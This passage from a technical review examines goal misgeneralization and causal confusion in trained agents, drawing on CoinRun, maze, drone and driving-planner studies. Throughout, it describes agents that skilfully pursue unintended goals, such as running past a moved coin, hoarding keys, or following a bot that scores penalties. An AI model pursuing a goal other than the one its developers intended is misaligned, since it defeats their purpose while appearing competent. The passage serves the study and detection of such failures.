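Network size is another possible explanation. *LiquidMPPI* (Nazarians, Karapetyan and Hakobyan, 2026) used liquid networks to predict how a drone would move, while a separate program tried thousands of possible commands and chose among them. On a demanding simulated course, with only eight units per network, the CfC and the LTC completed all 100 flights, while the LSTM failed 99 times. With 32 units and more training data, the LSTM completed every flight and the LTC failed once.

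A neural ODE with eight units also completed all 100 flights, although Vorbach and colleagues classify such networks as non-causal. Its success is another sign that belonging to the "causal" class predicts performance poorly, though predicting a drone's motion is a different task from finding a chair, and the neural ODE did very badly in some of the other tests. On a physical drone, the eight-unit CfC followed the same course with an average error of 0.207 metres, compared with 0.256 for the LSTM. Nazarians and colleagues say these demonstrations don't establish statistical reliability.

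None of these other groups repeated the flights to the chair. To repeat them convincingly, a group would need to train each design many times, fly every trained version, and include the paired edits that separate the chair from its surroundings.

It would also need a stronger baseline. In the *LiquidMPPI* simulations of the demanding course, plain physics equations had a lower average error than any of the learned models. The equivalent baseline for the chair task would be an ordinary object detector connected to the steering rule from the artificial flights, which turns the drone in proportion to the chair's distance from the centre of the image. Chahine and colleagues left detectors out because they wanted the networks to discover the target without labelled examples. But a drone with a detector would steer by the detected chair by design, so its success rate on the patio would show how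 much of the difficulty lies in recognising the right chair and how much in flying to it.

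## What does this evidence say about goal misgeneralization?

A drone that flies smoothly to the wrong chair still has its flying skills, but it uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization if the training signal was correct and the unintended goal shows up only in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward.

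*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to any learned system. The system's behaviour in the new setting must fit some goal other than the intended one. The system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could do the task well after a little extra training or prompting. It doesn't need to represent a goal internally. This definition suits most of the planners and drones discussed so far better, because they learned by imitation and never received a reward.

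### The coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a wide variety of randomly generated levels, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

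Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common, and moving it more often helped further. An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often that would happen with an invisible coin. The agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed moved coins slightly less often than this baseline, so it may not have ignored them completely. In a replication with a different training algorithm, Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward. They also found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere in the level.

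These percentages don't carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

### Competent at something else, or just failing?

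Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from plain failure. Let τ be the path that the agent takes. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

R is a possible goal, d is a fixed rule for choosing actions, and η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. If the agent earns little reward but p_agent is larger on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

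In a test on a small grid, a path that led reliably to the goal's old position was about 8 million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the fixed-rule explanation. The fixed-rule explanation fit better when a policy had memorised one route and got stuck after starting somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues use a looser version of the test, in which the system must visibly keep its skills and do nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was an ordinary failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles to follow it and scored worse than an agent moving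 at random. It kept following the bot even though it could observe the penalties it was getting.

By this test, the car that copies its last action at a red light doesn't qualify. The rule "repeat the last action" explains everything it does, and a car can follow that rule without aiming at any particular outcome. A car that follows its route well but drives into a stopped vehicle without slowing is harder to classify, because following a route takes skill. An engineer could briefly slow such a car from 9 to 6 metres per second on an empty road. If it were trying to hold 9, it would speed up again, whereas a car that copies its current speed would stay at 6.

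A planner that completes every overtaking manoeuvre it has begun would show goal misgeneralization if it could adapt the manoeuvre to different obstacles and return to its lane. It would be skilfully pursuing the goal of finishing the manoeuvre, when the intended goal is to overtake only if the other lane is clear. PlanT 2.0 only partly fits this description. In the rotation test, it planned to wait for oncoming traffic when the car pointed straight ahead, so it seems capable of the intended behaviour. But it didn't adapt its path to a closer obstacle, which looks more like a memorised movement than a goal. The researchers measured planned speeds, so we don't know how often it would have completed the manoeuvre.

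The drone that flies to a decoy chair is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization, if it does so repeatedly and from different starting points. It has to find the chair, turn towards it and approach, which are the skills the intended task requires. To count as goal misgeneralization, the drone must also be able to learn quickly to tell the decoy from the target. If its visual layers can't distinguish two red chairs at all, the problem is poor perception. The MIT group's success rates don't separate flights to a decoy from flights that went astray, so we can't tell from them how common goal misgeneralization was.

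Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes. This is less obvious on the road, where a car that fails to slow for a stopped vehicle can kill someone without pursuing any goal. The distinction is more useful for deciding how to fix a policy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using one model to predict how the world changes and another to predict reward. Improving the first model makes the policy more competent, but if the second is biased, the policy will also get better at reaching the wrong goal. Similarly, teaching PlanT 2.0 to adapt its path to closer obstacles would help it overtake when it should, but might also help it finish manoeuvres that it should abandon.

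### Is causal confusion the same thing?

Some researchers treat goal misgeneralization as another name for relying on shortcuts. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) says that goal misalignment is "also known as shortcut behavior" and often arises because the intended goal and a side goal share a common cause. In CoinRun, that cause is the program that puts both the coin and the wall at the end of each level. Shah and colleagues think that shortcuts in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization too. For example, a classifier that labels any animal in snow a wolf could be described as having the goal of detecting snow.

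In *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, Kirk and Krueger (2022) instead treat causal confusion as a possible cause of goal misgeneralization. They argue that a causally confused model may make bad predictions in new situations, or may competently pursue the wrong thing if it is confused about its goals. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) similarly note that earlier work on causal confusion studied agents that failed to learn any goal-directed behaviour, but that the same confusion can produce wrong goals.

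The evidence fits the second view better. The car at the red light is causally confused but has no competent wrong goal. Another game from Langosco and colleagues suggests that an agent can also have a competent wrong goal without being causally confused. Their agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys do cause chests to open, so the agent hadn't mistaken a coincidence for a cause. It had learned to pursue keys even when it had more than it needed. Someone who counts any wrong belief about what earns reward as causal confusion could still include this case, so the disagreement is partly about how to define the term.

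An agent can also learn a wrong goal because its reward model learned a shortcut, but this doesn't meet the definition of goal misgeneralization. In a task designed by Chen and colleagues, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples until the agent stands still. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. A reward model trained on comparisons of such runs can learn to reward calm water, and an agent trained on that reward may then stop anywhere. The mistake is in the training signal, since the agent would be pursuing the reward it was given.

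### Why training can't identify the goal

In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all lead to the same actions and the same reward. Bayes' rule shows why watching more of these levels doesn't help:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | goal A) / P(behaviour | goal B).

If both goals predict the same behaviour, the ratio of their likelihoods is 1, and even a million perfect runs leave the odds unchanged. In an invented example, an agent seeking the coin would miss a moved coin in 2% of levels, while one that just moves right would miss it in 60%. One miss would then multiply the odds in favour of "move right" by 30, and two independent misses would multiply them by 900.

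A good score and correct actions in training are therefore very weak evidence of which goal a policy has learned. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that gets the maximum score in Pong and chooses the right actions, but relies on a shortcut that this performance can't reveal. Agents with such shortcuts can fail even on simplified versions of their games.

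Moving the coin tests whether the agent heads for the coin or for the end of the level. It doesn't distinguish an agent that heads for the end wall from one that just moves right, so Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall passable.

| Level | Agent seeking the coin | Agent seeking the wall | Agent moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin next to the wall | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
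| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes to the wall |
| Coin moved, wall passable | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, a separate part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The part that chose actions and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

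The rotation test on PlanT 2.0 separated the car's heading from the state of the other lane in the same way. A drone test could put the target chair and a decoy in view together and swap their positions between flights.

### The same training, different goals

Even a well-designed test identifies the goal of only one trained network. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that its goal depended more on colour than on shape.

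Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original comparison was flawed because shrinking the image for the network made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a cleaner version and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but some had no preference. When the line was green, many chose the line.

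Much, but not all, of this apparent preference for shape can be explained more simply by the colour channel an agent relies on. Yellow in a digital image is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel will also respond to a green line, while one that uses the red channel will respond to a red line. In mazes with a plain black background, agents' choices between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

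Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who tested ten agents would probably have missed this behaviour, or might have thought it was typical if they had happened to train only that agent.

Goals may still be partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with a single goal and others with two goals in succession. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent, so that

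P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ turns any number into a probability. In agents trained without distracting objects, scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects that they had never had to choose between in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen.

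Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. Brown and Young's model of this process gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object with features φ changes the list of values w to

w + φ (v − φ · w) / ‖φ‖².

Suppose all values start at zero and training raises the goal object's value to v = 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the agent is next trained on a black cross, that object already has a value of 1 from "cross", so "black" and "cross" each gain only 0.5. The black cross is now worth 2 (0.5 + 1.5), but the red cross is worth 2.5 (1 + 1.5). The agent would tend to choose the old goal over the new one, even though it had learned to reach the new one reliably.

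The full model also allows for features that are easier to learn or that agents confuse with each other. It predicted agents' choices from their training history better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, although a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well. A developer could use such predictions to choose which pairs to test first. But the experiments used one type of network in simple mazes, with one seed per agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much the seed can matter.

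### Training against rare exceptions

The levels that reveal a wrong goal may be too rare to affect training. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one of every 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training pushes it only weakly to change. But its regret in that one level, the gap between the best possible reward and its own, could be the entire reward.

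*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. In simulated grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on randomly varied levels, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods can only help if they can generate situations that reveal when a policy has learned the wrong goal. For a driving planner, those would include a car that has begun to overtake and needs to pull back.

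*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports success with a different method. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any reward there, and then pursued the coin correctly. The method needs examples of the new situation but no labels.

### Looking inside the agents

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied what a CoinRun network had learned to recognise. They then tested their explanation by editing the network to make it blind to particular hazards and checking which hazards made the edited agents fail.

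However, dodging hazards is part of the agent's competence. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right both need to avoid enemies, so these edits can't distinguish their goals. Hilton and colleagues also proposed that networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied, and found some evidence by comparing interpretability with performance on new levels. If they are right, the coin's fixed position may have made the agent's goal harder to interpret as well as harder to learn. This is only a guess, because their comparison covered level variety in general.

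*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the goal more directly, in an agent trained to find cheese near the top right of a maze. The researchers found channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. Replacing the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else could redirect the agent, so the information about the cheese affected the agent's actions.

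The channels only partly determined where the agent went, though. When the replacement activity came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training. It therefore seems to have combined a tendency to follow the cheese with a tendency to go to the old location. Someone who watched only a few runs might have concluded that it had just one of these goals. In a similar experiment on a drone, researchers could replace the activity that tracks the target chair and check whether the drone turns towards the position encoded by the new activity.

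### What robust agents must have learned

If an agent did well under every possible change to its environment, it would be hard to argue that it relied on shortcuts. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*: an agent that makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes must have learned the causal structure behind the outcomes that matter to its goal, along with the probabilities involved. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, its causal model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall (its "regret") when that shortfall is small.

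The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a car is approaching a blind bend, and a stopped vehicle is behind it with probability q. Braking costs 1, and failing to brake for a vehicle costs 10. An experimenter leaves the road alone with probability p and otherwise clears it, and the car knows p. The vehicle is there with probability pq, so the car should brake when

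10pq > 1.

If the car starts to brake once p exceeds 0.5, q must be 0.2. The experimenter has learned how often vehicles stop behind the bend just by finding the value of p at which the car starts to brake.

The theorem depends on several premises:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of "local" interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule without regard to the other variables. These include changes to relevant variables that the agent can't observe.
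- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The decision must not affect the outcome by changing the environment. Classifying an image meets this condition, but driving and flying don't, because each action changes what happens next.
- The environment must not be one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a cause has no effect on the expected outcome.

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation". That would relax the condition about actions, but an agent would still have to be robust to changes in its environment.

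No finite set of tests can establish that. In the example, suppose the experimenter tries only p = 0 and p = 1. The car brakes at 1 but not at 0, as it would for any q above 0.1. If the experimenter adds tests at 0.4 and 0.6, and the car brakes only at 0.6, then q is between 0.17 and 0.25. This is useful, but it concerns one variable in one situation, and it assumes that the car also decides well between the tested values. A policy could memorise the right response to every test and fail on the next one. The 100 pairs of routes in *Fail2Drive* and the four places where Chahine and colleagues flew their drones can expose shortcuts, but passing these tests would not satisfy the theorem.

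The theorem also doesn't establish whether networks with equations that look causal, such as liquid networks, will be robust. Even a perfect causal model doesn't ensure that a policy has the right goal. Richens and Everitt also prove that such a model is enough to work out the best decisions for any goal that depends on its variables, so a drone with a perfect model of the woods could use it to reach the decoy as reliably as the target.
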